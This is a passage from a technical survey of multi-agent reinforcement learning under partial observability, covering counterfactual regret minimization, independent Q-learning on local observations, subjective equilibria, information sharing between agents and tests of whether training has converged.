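In a star with more than two agents, only the centre may influence transitions. The outer agents don't affect one another or future states, so they act together like a single opponent of the centre, and the two-player method still works. Park and colleagues use this to show that fictitious play converges to a stationary equilibrium on stars if play keeps visiting every state. Their agents see everyone's actions and know the transition probabilities, so they aren't independent learners.

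If policies may depend on the step, a planner can solve any of these networks by working backwards from the last step. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games* (Ma, 2026) replaces the planner with simultaneous policy updates whose last iterate converges. With $N$ agents, $H$ steps and $A$ actions, this takes about $N^2H^3\log A/\epsilon$ updates, up to further logarithms, or roughly 62,000 for three agents, ten steps, two actions and $\epsilon=0.1$. But every agent must know the whole model and see the others' current policies.

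### Private information in tree-shaped games

None of these methods allows private signals, but an older approach does for two-player zero-sum games with a fixed number of steps. Poker is its standard example. The approach requires perfect recall, meaning that a player never forgets its own signals and actions. Such a game forms a tree with a branch for every random event and every action. A player's decision points are its local histories, because it can't distinguish between positions in the tree that share the same local history.

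Zinkevich and colleagues introduced counterfactual regret minimization in 2008, a method that runs one small no-regret learner at each decision point. A game with two cards shows how it works. Both players put 1 in the pot. Player 1 draws a high or a low card with equal probability and looks at it, while player 2 doesn't see it. Player 1 can then check or bet. Checking wins 1 with the high card and loses 1 with the low one. If player 1 bets, player 2 can fold and lose 1, or call and win or lose 2.

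In equilibrium, player 1 always bets with the high card and bluffs with the low card a third of the time. Player 2 calls two thirds of the time.

Each player starts by choosing each action half the time. At each decision point, a player works out what each action would have earned, weighted by the probability that chance and the opponent would bring play there, leaving out the player's own choices. When player 2 faces a bet in the first round, the high and low cards each have weight ¼. Calling is worth $\frac14(-2)+\frac14(2)=0$ and folding is worth −½, while player 2's current mixture is worth −¼, so the regret is ¼ for calling and −¼ for folding. In the next round, each player chooses actions in proportion to their total regrets so far, ignoring negative totals.

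| Round | Player 1 bluffs | Player 2 calls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 25% | 100% |
| 4 to 6 | 0% | 100% |
| 7 | 0% | 40% |
| 8 and 9 | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 57% | 0% |

The current strategies swing widely, but their averages approach one third and two thirds. A player's regret over the whole game is at most the sum of its positive regrets at each decision point, so it goes to zero when they do. In a two-player zero-sum game, the average strategies then form a Nash equilibrium. Perfect recall also matters here because it lets a player write the average of several strategies as one strategy that depends on its history.

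The standard regret bound is

$$\mathrm{Reg}_i(T)\le\frac{D\,|I_i|\sqrt{A_i}}{\sqrt T},$$

where $D$ is the range of payoffs, $|I_i|$ is the number of decision points and $A_i$ is the number of actions. Player 1 has two decision points in the toy game, so the bound falls to 0.1 after 12,800 rounds. An agent with binary signals and actions has 699,050 local histories over ten steps. With the same range of payoffs, it would need about $1.6\times10^{15}$ rounds.

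A tree treats every route to a state as a separate node, so its size grows exponentially with the horizon. Daskalakis and colleagues point out that this growth makes trees a poor fit for general zero-sum Markov games, even when the players see the state. Some growth of this kind is unavoidable with private signals, since the hard games of Liu, Szepesvári and Jin were also zero-sum.

The basic method also needs the whole tree and the opponent's strategy to compute its weights. Kozuno and colleagues removed that requirement in 2021 by having players learn from the games they play and update only the decision points they pass through. Players correct for the missing data by dividing each outcome by the probability that their own choices led to it. If player 1 bluffs 20% of the time and loses 2 on a bluff, the loss counts as 10 in that round and as 0 in rounds without a bluff. A small constant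 added to the denominator keeps rare actions from producing enormous estimates. With high probability, the average strategies approach equilibrium at a rate of $1/\sqrt T$.

### Which partially observable games have a proof

Kozuno and colleagues described their setting as a two-player zero-sum partially observable Markov game with perfect recall. Jordan and Kamgarpour's claim to give the first proof for independent learners in partially observable Markov games is therefore too broad if taken literally. Their result is new for games with a potential and any number of players, and they list two-player zero-sum games as a possible extension.

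| | Kozuno and colleagues | Jordan and Kamgarpour |
|---|---|---|
| Players | Two | Any number |
| Rewards | Directly opposed | Stage potential |
| Dynamics | May be coupled | Decoupled |
| Memory | Full local history | Short window |
| What converges | Average strategies | At least one joint policy in the run |
| What drives the cost | Number of local histories | Window length and how well the run covers the windows |

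A sender and a jammer with noisy sensors could use the tree method even if jammed packets stay in the sender's buffer. The method doesn't apply to the three-agent channel, because the agents' rewards don't sum to zero. Jordan and Kamgarpour's theorem may apply to that channel with lost packets and a 60% sensor, but neither result applies with retransmission.

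## Q-learning on local observations

The simplest independent learner runs ordinary Q-learning and treats its latest observation as if it were the state. It keeps a table of estimates $Q_i(o_i,a_i)$ of the future reward from playing $a_i$ after observing $o_i$. When it then earns $r_i$ and observes $o_i'$, it updates one entry:

$$Q_i(o_i,a_i)\leftarrow Q_i(o_i,a_i)+\frac1k\Big(r_i+\gamma\max_{a_i'}Q_i(o_i',a_i')-Q_i(o_i,a_i)\Big).$$

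Here $k$ is the number of times the agent has played $a_i$ after observing $o_i$. A second table, $V_i(o_i)$, can estimate the value of the agent's current policy using a similar update without the maximum. Jin and colleagues studied this kind of independent Q-learning under weak coupling.

### What the estimates converge to

The usual convergence proof for Q-learning doesn't apply when states are hidden. *Convergence of Finite Memory Q-Learning for POMDPs* (Kara and Yüksel, 2021) proves that a single agent's estimates still converge. *Independent Learning in Mean-Field Games* (Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel, 2022) applies this result to games, because an agent whose opponents follow fixed memoryless policies faces a POMDP.

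The estimates converge with probability 1 if all policies stay fixed, every action keeps a positive probability, and the joint state settles into the same long-run frequencies from any starting point. The step size $1/k$ also matters because it gives every visit equal weight. For example, if a hidden state alternated between two values and the agent learned only on every other step, its estimates would reflect only one value.

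The limits are the exact values of an implied decision process whose states are the agent's observations. Let $B_i(s\mid o_i)$ be the share of time that the game is in state $s$ when the agent observes $o_i$, as in Barfuss and Mann's formula. For a single agent, the implied rewards and transitions are

$$\hat r(o,a)=\sum_sB(s\mid o)\,r(s,a),\qquad \hat P(o'\mid o,a)=\sum_{s,s'}B(s\mid o)\,P(s'\mid s,a)\,O(o'\mid s').$$

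In a game, one also averages over the other agents' actions. The implied process behaves as if the hidden state were redrawn from $B$ at every step, regardless of what the agent just did.

The example of two look-alike states from the discussion of memory shows how misleading this can be. The right action, A in state 1 and B in state 2, earns 1 and switches the state, while the wrong one earns −1 and leaves the state unchanged. Because there is only one observation, the implied process has only one state. An agent that plays A with probability $p$ spends a share $1-p$ of its time in state 1, so on average A earns $1-2p$ and B earns $2p-1$.

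With $p=0.2$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the estimates converge to 6 for A and 4.8 for B. An agent that acted on these estimates and always played A would earn −8 at best. The value table converges to −3.6, the correct average value of the current policy. The error is in the estimate for A, which assumes that the agent would still spend 80% of its time in state 1. It spends that much time there only because it usually plays B.

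In a fully observed decision process, the limit of Q-learning doesn't depend on how the agent explores. Here it does, and setting $p=0.8$ reverses which action has the higher estimate. An agent that always shifts most of its probability to the action with the higher estimate would therefore alternate between favoring A and favoring B.

### Long phases and random inertia

The convergence result holds only while no agent changes its policy. Arslan and Yüksel (2017), in *Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Teams and Games*, therefore divide play into long phases. During a phase, each agent keeps its policy fixed apart from some random exploration, so that its estimates can settle. At the end of the phase, the agent keeps its policy if it is a best reply according to those estimates. Otherwise, it either switches to a best reply or, with some probability, keeps its old policy anyway, which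 is called inertia.

Inertia breaks the cycle in which the three channel agents, whose buffers are always full, all send and then all wait. Suppose the estimates are accurate and each agent that would gain by switching does so with probability ½. Sometimes only some of the agents switch, and the others then would no longer gain by switching. If all three start out waiting, they reach an equilibrium after three rounds of switching on average.

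Arslan and Yüksel's agents see the full state. Their method reaches equilibrium in weakly acyclic games, where agents can get from any joint policy to an equilibrium through some sequence of best replies, one agent at a time. Finite games with an exact potential are weakly acyclic because the potential rises each time an agent switches to a best reply.

But the equilibrium may be poor. In the channel calculation, 31% of runs end with only agent 2 sending, for a total reward of 1 instead of 2. *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games* (Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel, 2019) modifies the method to find the best joint policy in teams, where all agents share a reward, and in common-interest games, where rewards may differ but there is a set of joint policies that every agent strictly prefers to all others.

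The method has two time scales. Within a phase, Q-learning evaluates the current policies. Across phases, the agents search for better policies, and each agent estimates the best score it could achieve from its scores in a window of recent phases. An agent can then detect that its policy scores below this estimate, even when it couldn't improve its score by changing only its own policy.

The agents, which see the full state but not one another's actions, converge to an optimal joint policy in a probabilistic sense. They do so with probability 1 if only optimal policies meet their preset target scores. Setting such targets requires knowing roughly how good the optimum is. If the channel agents shared the total reward, this method would lead them to the outcome worth 2. With their own rewards, they don't have a common interest, because agent 2 does best when it sends alone.

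### When every agent is satisfied

In their 2022 paper, Yongacoglu and colleagues ask where phased learning leads when agents see only part of the state. An agent can't calculate its true gain from deviating, but it can compare its two tables. It is satisfied if

$$V_i(o_i)\ \ge\ \max_{a_i}Q_i(o_i,a_i)-\epsilon\quad\text{for every observation } o_i,$$

where both tables have converged under the current joint policy. A joint policy that satisfies every agent is a subjective $\epsilon$-equilibrium. In the look-alike example with $\epsilon=1$, the agent is satisfied only if it plays A between about 45% and 55% of the time.

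The paper studies mean-field games with finitely many agents. All agents have the same reward function, transition probabilities and set of local states. They affect one another only through the mean field, which is the share of agents in each local state. The channel example isn't a mean-field game, because agent 2 has two neighbours and the others have one. The paper compares four observation channels.

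| What an agent sees | What its estimates converge to | Does a subjective $\epsilon$-equilibrium exist for every $\epsilon>0$? |
|---|---|---|
| Every agent's local state | True values | Yes |
| Its own local state and the mean field | True values if the other agents all use the same policy | Yes |
| Its own local state and a coarse summary of the mean field | Values of the implied process | Left open |
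| Only its own local state | Values of the implied process | Left open |

Symmetry between agents explains the second row. If the other agents all use the same policy, swapping two of them doesn't affect the agent, so knowing how many agents are in each state is as good as knowing which ones. This no longer holds when their policies differ. In the paper's example, agent 1 stays where it is and agent 2 moves to state 2 whenever it can. Agent 3, in state 0, sees one agent in each of the three states. If it sees this twice in a row, the agent in state 1 must be agent 1, because agent 2 would have left. Agent 3 can't work this out from a single observation, so the observation can't serve as a proper state.

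The last row has a partial answer for games with many agents. Under further conditions, a game with enough agents has an ordinary approximate equilibrium in memoryless policies, because the mean field barely changes. This result holds only for a particular starting distribution, and the paper suggests that it could lead to an existence proof for subjective equilibria.

### Satisficing paths

The decentralized algorithm needs no best replies at all. In each phase, every agent does the following:

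1. It keeps its policy fixed and estimates $Q_i$ and $V_i$ from scratch.
2. If it is satisfied, allowing a small extra margin $d_i$ for noise, it keeps the policy.
3. If not, it draws a new policy at random from a finite list with probability $e_i$, and otherwise keeps the old one.

A satisficing path is a sequence of joint policies in which agents don't change their policies while they are satisfied. If such a path leads from every joint policy to a subjective equilibrium, unsatisfied agents that change policies at random will eventually follow one.

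Symmetry also ensures that these paths exist. Two agents with the same policy have the same subjective values, so either both are satisfied or neither is. The agents can therefore be grouped by policy. If a group is unsatisfied, all its members can adopt another group's policy, which leaves one fewer group. Repeating this leads either to a joint policy that satisfies everyone or to a single unsatisfied group, whose members can all switch to an equilibrium together. The argument fails on an irregular graph, because two agents in different positions can follow the same policy while only one is satisfied.

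For agents that see the mean field, the convergence theorem has these conditions:

- The joint state keeps visiting every combination of local states.
- All agents choose from the same list of policies, which contains a subjective equilibrium. A fine enough grid of policies does.
- Every policy on the list gives every action a positive probability.
- The margins $d_i$ are small, and the phases are long and start at the same time for everyone.

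In every sufficiently late phase, the agents are then at a subjective $\epsilon$-equilibrium with probability at least $1-\xi$. A smaller $\xi$ requires longer phases. If agents see every local state, the same method reaches a true $\epsilon$-equilibrium. If they observe less than the mean field, the theorem has to assume that a subjective equilibrium exists.

Yongacoglu and colleagues simulated 20 agents in an epidemic. Each agent was in good, medium or bad health and could go out, wait or seek care. It saw its own health and whether at least 35% of agents were in bad health. They ran the simulation 250 times, with each run divided into phases of 25,000 steps. All 20 agents were satisfied by the sixth phase in 58% of runs and by the twentieth in 84%.

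These figures are less impressive than they look. The list contained about $10^{22}$ policies per agent, far too many for a random search to find a rare one, so a large share of them must have been satisfactory. The algorithm let an agent keep its policy if its estimated loss was at most 6.5 in discounted terms, or 1.3 per step, while going out was worth 5. The experiment counted satisfied agents but didn't measure how much they could actually have gained by changing policy.

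### Real gains that satisfied agents miss

A subjective equilibrium can be far from a Nash equilibrium, even when agents may deviate only to memoryless policies. Suppose two radios each choose frequency A or B at every step. A radio earns 1 for using A twice in a row, 2 for using B twice in a row and 0 for switching. It loses 0.3 whenever both use the same frequency. Neither radio's observation includes the frequency it used last.

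If both use A 95% of the time, a radio earns about 0.64 per step. In the implied process, A is worth 0.665 and B only 0.085, because B has nearly always followed A. Based on its tables, the radio could therefore gain at most 0.03 per step, but it would earn 1.78 if it used B 95% of the time instead.

In a mean-field game, a radio would see its own last frequency and avoid this mistake, but it could still miss other gains. Suppose a radio earns 1 if it avoids the frequency the other used one step earlier, and 0 otherwise. Each radio sees only its own last frequency and repeats it 95% of the time. The other radio is equally likely to have used either frequency, so both choices look equally good and both radios are exactly satisfied with ½ per step. A radio that kept its frequency after a success and changed it after a failure would earn 0.95 per step. The paper's definition of a true best reply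 allows this use of past rewards.

Yongacoglu and colleagues acknowledge that a subjective equilibrium may be a poor approximation of a true one, but they defend it as a prediction of what independent learners will do. Agents can check from their own data whether they have reached a subjective equilibrium, which they can't do for a Nash equilibrium. Once they are satisfied, their data give them no reason to change, so they keep behaving the same way. The definition also allows similar agents to settle on different policies, as they often did in the simulation.

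This prediction is reasonable for agents that judge their policies only by these two tables. But a radio that used mostly B for one phase and compared its average reward with the previous phase's would discover the gain at once. The 2019 method of Yongacoglu and colleagues compares phases in this way.

### Q-learning with a window

Memory can also correct the estimates. Kara and Yüksel let a single agent run Q-learning on its last $N+1$ observations and the $N$ actions between them. The estimates again converge to the values of an implied process, which now assumes that the hidden state at the start of the window follows its long-run distribution under the exploration policy. If the agent then follows the policy that these estimates recommend, its expected loss compared with the best full-history policy is at most

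$$\frac{2\bar r}{1-\gamma}\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^tL_t,$$

where $\bar r$ is the largest absolute reward. $L_t$ is the expected distance, under the least favourable policy, between the agent's true belief at the end of a window that starts at step $t$ and the belief that the implied process assigns. The bound counts rewards only from the moment the first window is full.

In the look-alike example, the last action reveals the current state, so $L_t=0$ for $N=1$ and Q-learning finds the alternating policy. Without memory of the last action, the coin-flip policy was the only exact fixed point of Q-learning.

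A small $L_t$ is a milder form of filter stability than Jordan and Kamgarpour's, because it averages over signals.

Longer windows are expensive. For the step size $1/k$, Kara and Yüksel give a sample requirement that grows like

$$\frac{(OA)^{N/(1-\gamma)}}{(1-\gamma)^4\epsilon^2},$$

where $O$ and $A$ are the numbers of observations and actions. With two of each, $\gamma=0.9$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, this is about $10^{12}$ samples for $N=1$ and $10^{18}$ for $N=2$. Other step sizes can do better.

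Agents in a game could use such windows during each phase. If the other agents also have finite memories, those memories become part of the hidden state, and the estimates still converge under the same mixing conditions. The bound on the loss is harder to use because the agent's belief about its neighbours' states and memories must fade too. It also covers only one agent's reply to fixed policies, whereas Jordan and Kamgarpour's 2026 theorem covers all the agents learning on windows together, under stronger conditions.

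## Letting agents share information

No convergence theorem for independent learners covers the channel with retransmission and noisy sensors. Some guarantees hold again if the agents can exchange messages. The strength of these guarantees depends on what the agents send, how soon it arrives and whether they keep sending messages after training.

### A coordinator that nobody has to build

The belief method for a single agent fails in games because agents with private signals have no common belief, but sharing data gives them one. In *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012) consider a team with a common objective and imagine a coordinator who sees only what all the agents know.

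Their smallest example has two agents and a single decision. Both agents see one public bit, and each also sees its own private bit and picks one of two actions. Each agent has 16 possible rules for choosing an action from the two bits, so a brute-force search compares 256 pairs of rules. The coordinator instead waits for the public bit and then gives each agent a prescription, which maps its private bit to an action. Each agent has four possible prescriptions, so the coordinator compares 16 pairs for each value of the public bit, or 32 in all.

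Over many steps, the same cycle repeats:

1. The coordinator reads the common record $c_t$ and picks a prescription $g_{i,t}$ for each agent. The prescription assigns an action to everything the agent's private memory might contain, including its latest signal.
2. Each agent applies its prescription to what its memory actually contains.
3. Each agent adds a fixed part of its data to the common record.

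The coordinator faces an ordinary POMDP. Its hidden state consists of the true state and all the private memories $p_t$, its actions are the prescriptions, and its observations are the additions to the record. To choose well it needs only the belief

$$b_t(s,p)=\Pr(s_t=s,\ p_t=p\mid c_t,\,g_1,\dots,g_{t-1}).$$

The agents don't need a real coordinator, because they all see the same record and each can run the same calculation to find its own prescription. The result is the team's best joint policy under that sharing rule. If the agents instead took turns improving their own policies, they might stop at an equilibrium with a lower reward.

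Agents have fewer possible prescriptions when they share information promptly. If the channel agents share all readings and actions one step late, each agent's private memory holds only its latest reading, so it has four possible prescriptions. If they share only every third step, the private memory can grow to three readings and two actions. That memory has 32 possible contents, which gives the agent about 4.3 billion possible prescriptions.

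Sharing also improves agents' beliefs about the state. In the earlier example with retransmission, agent 1 read "full", transmitted, and averaged over what agent 2 might have seen to estimate a 0.643 chance that its own buffer was still full. That chance rises to 0.886 if agent 2 reports that it read "full" and transmitted, and falls to 0.4 if agent 2 reports that it read "empty" and waited. Because the report includes agent 2's action, agent 1 no longer needs to know agent 2's policy for this update.

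### Quasi-polynomial learning for a few agents

Being able to compute beliefs without knowing the other agents' policies matters most when agents have different rewards. Team members follow the agreed prescriptions, but a self-interested agent may secretly deviate, which would make beliefs that rely on its prescription wrong. Liu and Zhang (2023), in *Partially Observable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Information Sharing*, therefore require that beliefs based on the common record don't depend on past policies. Sharing everything immediately or one step late satisfies this condition. Their examples with longer delays also require that either no agent's actions affect the state or only one agent's do. The retransmission channel meets neither restriction.

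They also require the agents' pooled signals to be informative, much as in the weakly revealing condition. For some $\theta>0$, any two beliefs $b$ and $b'$ about the state must satisfy

$$\|O^\top b-O^\top b'\|_1\ \ge\ \theta\,\|b-b'\|_1,$$

where $O$ is the joint observation matrix. For the channel's three sensors, $\theta$ is again $0.8^3\approx0.51$. Liu and Zhang prove that with only one of the two ingredients, sharing or informative signals, finding an approximate equilibrium is PSPACE-hard, even if the agents have a common reward.

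Their method keeps only the last $L$ steps of the common record and computes beliefs as if every state had been equally likely before those steps. The resulting error is small on average if $L$ is at least proportional to $\theta^{-4}\log(S/\epsilon)$, where $S$ is the number of states. Accurate sensors shorten this window, whereas they could violate Jordan and Kamgarpour's condition, which had to hold after every signal.

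The windows become the states of an ordinary Markov game in which the actions are prescriptions, and a central program solves that game backwards from the last step. To learn the game from data, the program estimates how likely each private memory is and what signals follow each action, so it never has to try every prescription. It finds an approximate Nash equilibrium if the agents' interests are identical or directly opposed, and otherwise an approximate CCE or a correlated equilibrium. With $H$ steps per episode, the number of samples is at most about

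$$(AO)^{C\theta^{-4}\log\frac{SHO}{\theta\epsilon}},$$

where $C$ is an unspecified constant, and $A$ and $O$ now count *joint* actions and *joint* signals.

Those joint counts limit the method to a few agents. With binary actions and signals, $AO=4^n$ for $n$ agents. In the channel, the exponent also grows exponentially with $n$, because $\theta=0.8^n$ and each extra agent multiplies $\theta^{-4}$ by 2.4. Even with three agents, $\epsilon=0.1$ and $C=1$, the window is shorter than the episode only if the episode lasts more than about 135 steps. Liu and Zhang list a decentralized algorithm without this exponential growth as an open problem. They avoid the growth in one case, a team with one-step delay whose states, sensors and rewards all separate by agent, but such agents have little to coordinate.

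Their experiments support sharing in practice. They trained two standard deep-learning algorithms on three cooperative tasks, with sharing delays ranging from zero to infinity. In five of the six combinations, shorter delays gave faster learning and higher final rewards. They also compared their own method with two earlier methods that use common information, on two small benchmarks. Their method did clearly better on a game with two doors and a tiger. On a box-pushing task, it did better at four of five horizons but scored lower at the shortest, 62.78 against 64.22.

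In *Principled Learning-to-Communicate with Quasi-Classical Information Structures*, Liu, You and Zhang (2026) study teams that learn what messages to send and whose reward includes a penalty for sending them. The problem is intractable in general if an agent can affect what a teammate later observes without the teammate learning what the agent knew. If teammates always learn this, the information structure is called quasi-classical. The paper gives quasi-polynomial algorithms for several quasi-classical cases under further conditions.

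This suggests first allowing messages from an agent to those whose later readings it affects. With retransmission, agent 2's packets affect agent 1's later readings, so agent 2's data should reach agent 1 by then. Sharing with a one-step delay achieves that. If packets are lost instead, no agent affects another's readings, so the channel is quasi-classical without any messages.

### Compressing the common record

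Yang and Doan replace the growing record with finite memories. All agents keep a shared memory $w$, which they update by a fixed rule from the latest messages and actions. Each agent also keeps a local memory $l_i$, updated by its own fixed rule. Agent $i$ acts on $\hat h_i=(w,l_i,o_i)$, where $o_i$ is its latest signal.

The agents learn by natural policy gradient. With softmax policies, each round multiplies an action's probability by a factor that depends on its advantage $A_i$:

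$$\pi_i^{t+1}(a_i\mid\hat h_i)\ \propto\ \pi_i^t(a_i\mid\hat h_i)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{\eta\,A_i^{\pi^t}(\hat h_i,a_i)}{1-\gamma}\Big).$$

All agents update at the same time. If the game has a potential, the average Nash gap over $T$ rounds is at most

$$O\!\Big(\sqrt{\frac{n}{aT}}\Big)+\frac{2\sqrt2\,\phi_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{d_b^2+\frac{3Mn}{a(1-\gamma)}\,d_b}.$$

The first term shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$, but the second, which measures the loss from compression, doesn't shrink. The quantity $d_b$ is the largest distance between the belief based on the full record and the belief based on $w$, and $\phi_{\max}$ is the largest value of the stage potential. The constant $a$ is the smallest probability that an agent gives to its best actions in any memory, and $M$ is one over the smallest share of discounted time that any policy spends in any memory.

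A larger memory can reduce $d_b$, but it raises $M$, which is at least the number of possible memories. With two agents, binary signals and actions, and the two-step memory from Yang and Doan's experiments, each agent has 128 possible values of $\hat h_i$. If $\gamma=0.9$ and the stage potential is between 0 and 1, no agent can gain more than 10 by deviating, so the bound is informative only if $d_b$ is below about 0.000016. In the lost-packets channel, a shared memory of two readings and two actions leaves $d_b$ above 0.1, because one older reading can still change the belief by 0.2.

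The theorem also assumes that the agents know their advantages exactly. Yang and Doan note that agents could estimate them from data, but the bound doesn't include the estimation error. $M$ can also be infinite, for example when memories start empty and an agent never transmits, because that agent never reaches a memory containing a transmission.

Sharing can also destroy the potential, as it did when agent 2 could see agent 1's buffer. Seeing a neighbour's actions one step late can have the same effect, even when collisions destroy packets. A common reward rules this problem out, and all three of Yang and Doan's benchmarks have one:

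- **Tiger.** Two agents choose between listening and opening one of two doors. The treasure is worth 10, the tiger costs 100 and listening costs 1.
- **Broadcast channel.** Two nodes share a channel, with the same rewards as in the example of Bernstein and colleagues.
- **Foraging.** Two agents look for one food item on a 4×4 grid and see only one cell around them.

In the first two tasks, agents with a two-step memory earned more than agents that used only their current signal, and the memoryless agents failed to learn the broadcast channel at all. For foraging, the paper shows a single run in which the agents moved together and collected the food. These results don't test the theorem, because the agents used neural networks with shared weights, estimated advantages and a related algorithm. They also don't separate the effect of memory from that of communication, since the agents with memory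 also received each other's past signals.

### What separates the past from the future

Altabaa and Yang (2024), in *On the Role of Information Structure in Reinforcement Learning*, ask how much data a game requires, given which variables affect which others. They draw the game as a directed graph. For two agents and three steps, the graph looks like this, with each pair of actions written on the arrow to the state it helps determine:

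$$\begin{array}{ccccc}
o_{1,1}&&o_{1,2}&&o_{1,3}\\
\uparrow&&\uparrow&&\uparrow\\
s_1&\xrightarrow{\;a_{1,1},\,a_{2,1}\;}&s_2&\xrightarrow{\;a_{1,2},\,a_{2,2}\;}&s_3\\
\downarrow&&\downarrow&&\downarrow\\
o_{2,1}&&o_{2,2}&&o_{2,3}
\end{array}$$

The drawing omits the arrows into the actions because those arrows are part of the policies. Between steps 2 and 3, every route from past observations to future ones passes through the hidden state $s_3$, so $s_3$ alone is the smallest set of variables, hidden or visible, that blocks them all.

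The number of values this set can take limits how complicated the observable data can be. With two buffers, the set can take four values. A table of the probabilities of every five-step future after every five-step past has about a million rows and a million columns, but its rank is at most four. If bursts of interference lasted several steps, the set would also have to include whether a burst was under way, and could take eight values.

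This count is the key quantity in Altabaa and Yang's upper bound on the number of samples needed to learn a near-optimal team policy or an approximate equilibrium. The bound covers games whose observations are informative enough. The count still doubles with every added buffer, and Liu and Zhang point out that the algorithm also relies on computations with no known efficient method.

Messages between agents change only the arrows into the actions, so they do not change the separating set. If a central learner already collects every agent's data, letting the agents also communicate while acting therefore does not improve this count. In Liu and Zhang's results, by contrast, sharing information makes the computation manageable.

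### Messages between neighbours

All these methods give every agent the same record. On a large network, an agent may be able to communicate only with its neighbours, and the links may change over time. *Almost Sure Convergence of Networked Policy Gradient over Time-Varying Networks* (Aydın and Eksin, 2024) studies such networks for Markov potential games. The agents exchange policy parameters instead of readings, and every agent sees the full state.

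Each agent's policy depends on the state and on everyone's parameters, so each agent keeps an estimate of all the others' parameters. In every round, the agents play for a random number of steps, estimate their gradients and update their own parameters. They then average their estimates with those of their current neighbours. The network can be disconnected at any moment, as long as the links that keep recurring connect all the agents and each recurs within a bounded time. The agents also need a shared random seed to set the length of play, and must observe the joint action at one step of each round.

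With step sizes proportional to $t^{-b}$ and $\tfrac12<b<1$, the parameters approach a stationary point of the potential with probability 1. The number of rounds until the expected squared gradient has fallen below $\epsilon$ at least once is of order

$$\epsilon^{-1/\min(b,\,1-b)}.$$

The best rate, $\epsilon^{-2}$, requires $b=\tfrac12$, which the probability-1 result excludes. At $b=0.6$ the rate is $\epsilon^{-2.5}$, so halving the gradient takes 32 times as many rounds, compared with 16 times as many at $b=\tfrac12$.

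Aydın and Eksin call the limit an approximate Nash equilibrium, but a zero gradient only rules out gains from small parameter changes. The deviations are also unusual for a Nash equilibrium, because when an agent changes its parameters and tells its neighbours, the others' policies change as well.

In one test, five sellers with identical rewards had to time their deliveries to meet demand. Over 100 repetitions, sellers whose policies used the others' parameters earned more than sellers with independent policies. The shape of the network made little difference by the end.

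Varela, Sardinha and Melo (2025), in *Networked Agents in the Dark*, drop the assumption that agents see the state. Each agent has its own signals and rewards, and agents exchange messages only between training episodes. For every step of an episode, agent $i$ computes a target from its reward and its estimate of what comes next:

$$y_i=r_i+\gamma V_i(o_i').$$

The agents then average these targets with their neighbours several times and use the result in place of their own targets, so each learns to raise the team's reward. Suppose the agents on the line 1–2–3 have targets 1, 0 and 0, and each gives every neighbour's target a weight of ⅓ and its own the remaining weight. After one round of averaging, the targets are ⅔, ⅓ and 0. After ten rounds, all three are within 0.01 of the true average, ⅓.

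Repeated averaging provably converges to the true average, even when links fail at random. Varela and colleagues prove nothing about the learning that follows. The average of the agents' local estimates may not equal the value of their joint situation, and whether the method earns higher returns has to be tested by experiment. The table gives average returns for the actor-critic version on three of their six tasks, using the best of 41 checkpoints in each case.

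| Task | No messages | Averaging value networks only | Full method | Central training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging, easy | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Foraging, hard | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Tag | 19.10 | 19.63 | 26.09 | 26.63 |

Whether messages helped depended on their content. Agents that averaged only the weights of their value networks did worse on foraging than agents that sent nothing. The method helped less with Q-learning. On Tag, it scored 15.77, compared with 15.54 without messages and 23.27 for central training.

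In the lost-packets channel with visible buffers, averaging the rewards exactly would give the agents a common objective. As calculated earlier, gradient learners would then reach a total of 0.80 per step instead of 0.43. But the full method also occasionally averages the agents' policy weights, which pulls them towards the same behaviour. If all three agents followed one memoryless policy, they could earn at most 0.47, because the better outcome requires agent 2 to stay silent while the others send.

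The last table compares the methods by what the agents have to send.

| Work | What agents send | How often | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nayyar and colleagues | Readings and actions, by a fixed rule | Throughout play, at once or with a delay | Best joint policy for a team, if the planner knows the model |
| Liu and Zhang | Readings and, in most patterns, actions | Every step, at most one step late in the channel | Approximate equilibrium with quasi-polynomial data, for a few agents |
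| Yang and Doan | Part of their readings and actions | Every step | Average gap of order $T^{-1/2}$ plus a compression error, given a potential and exact advantages |
| Aydın and Eksin | Estimates of everyone's policy parameters | After every update, to current neighbours | Stationary point with probability 1, given a potential and a visible state |
| Varela and colleagues | Value targets and, periodically, network weights | Between training episodes only | Agreement on the average in the limit, none for learning |

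## Checking whether a run has converged

A flat reward curve is weak evidence that independent learners have converged. In the best-response cycle, where all three channel agents send in one round and wait in the next, the total reward alternates between −1.8 and 0. Its average over any even number of rounds is −0.9, so a curve smoothed over such a window is flat even though every policy changes completely each round. The curve can also be flat at an equilibrium, or at a stationary point where one agent could gain a lot by making a large change to its policy. Measuring how much an agent could gain by changing its policy distinguishes these cases.

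### The best-response test

While the other agents' policies stay fixed, ordinary single-agent reinforcement learning can search for a better policy for the remaining agent. The test has five steps:

1. Save the joint policy $\pi$ at one moment of the run and freeze it, including any random exploration that the agents will keep using.
2. Pick an agent $i$ and train a new policy $b_i$ from scratch against the frozen policies of the others.
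3. Run fresh episodes with $b_i$ and with the original policy, and estimate the gain
$$G_i=\hat V_i(b_i,\pi_{-i})-\hat V_i(\pi).$$
4. Do the same for the other agents and report the largest gain, or zero if none is positive.
5. Repeat everything with a longer memory for $b_i$, at other moments of the run and with other random seeds. Then change $\pi$ slightly, let all the agents resume learning and see where they go.

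Apart from sampling error, the largest gain is a lower bound on the Nash gap, because training may have missed a better deviation. A large gain therefore shows that $\pi$ is not an equilibrium, but $\pi$ may still not be one when the gain is small.

Training from scratch matters because the agent's current policy may be stuck, as it was for the radio that always used frequency A. A deviator that started from this policy would keep using A and gain nothing. A deviator that started by choosing each frequency half the time would move towards B and find the policy that earns twice as much.

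*Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) builds such a test into training. The agents play eight games with partly conflicting goals, and each agent's payoff is the probability that it achieves its own goal. If the test's search finds a gain above 0.05, the agents train once more and the search runs again. Adalat and colleagues say that the test cannot certify an equilibrium because the search is limited and there is sampling noise.

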